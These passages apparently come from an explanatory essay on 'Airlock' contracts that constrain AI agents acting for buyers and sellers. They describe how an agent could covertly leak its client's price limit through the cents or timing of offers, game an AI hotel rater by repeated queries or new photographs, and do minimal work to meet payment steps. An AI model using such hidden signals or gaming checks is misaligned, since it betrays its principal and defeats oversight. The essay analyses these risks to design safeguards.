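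Information is difficult to control once the agent has it. Even if the contract forbids a buyer's agent to send messages about its client's highest price, the agent could reveal a limit of 870 euros by offering a friendly hotel 153.87, using the 87 cents to signal the limit. A clause that allows only offers in multiples of ten euros would make such signals harder, but the agent could still use the order or timing of its offers. If no information has left the Airlock, deleting the agent's memory at the end removes what it learned. But when the agent's language model runs on another company's servers, that company receives everything the agent reads. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest running the model on protected hardware if the parties don't want this.

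For judgments of quality, the contract relies on an agreed expert, such as the model that rates the hotels. Suppose the model passes a bad hotel one time in ten. An agent that could ask ten times would have a 65% chance of getting at least one pass. Accepting only the first answer prevents this for a single hotel, but an agency with ten bad partner hotels has the same 65% chance that at least one of them passes, if the errors are independent. The agent might also get a new rating by submitting different photographs, so the contract should specify which evidence counts. The parties can test the expert on misleading descriptions before they sign, though an agency that profits from bad hotels will keep looking for descriptions that get them passed.

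A promise to try hard has no obvious formal version. The usual substitute is to pay for results, as the travel contract does. This moves risk to the contractor. If the consulate refuses the visa, the agency gets nothing, however well it prepared the application. The parties could instead tie payment to steps that the Airlock can record, such as collecting offers from five hotels, but a lazy agent would then ask the five that reply fastest.

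This requires a host that both parties accept, and rival companies or hostile states may not agree on one. They could each run an Airlock and require both Airlocks to approve every payment. Neither side could then spend the money alone, but either could block a payment that the other had earned. A blockchain avoids this problem for money, but not for documents that must stay secret. The choice of host also affects outsiders, because an Airlock can enforce threats as well as promises. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that some contracts should need additional approval or disclosure, but parties that want to make threats would have a reason to choose a host that requires neither.
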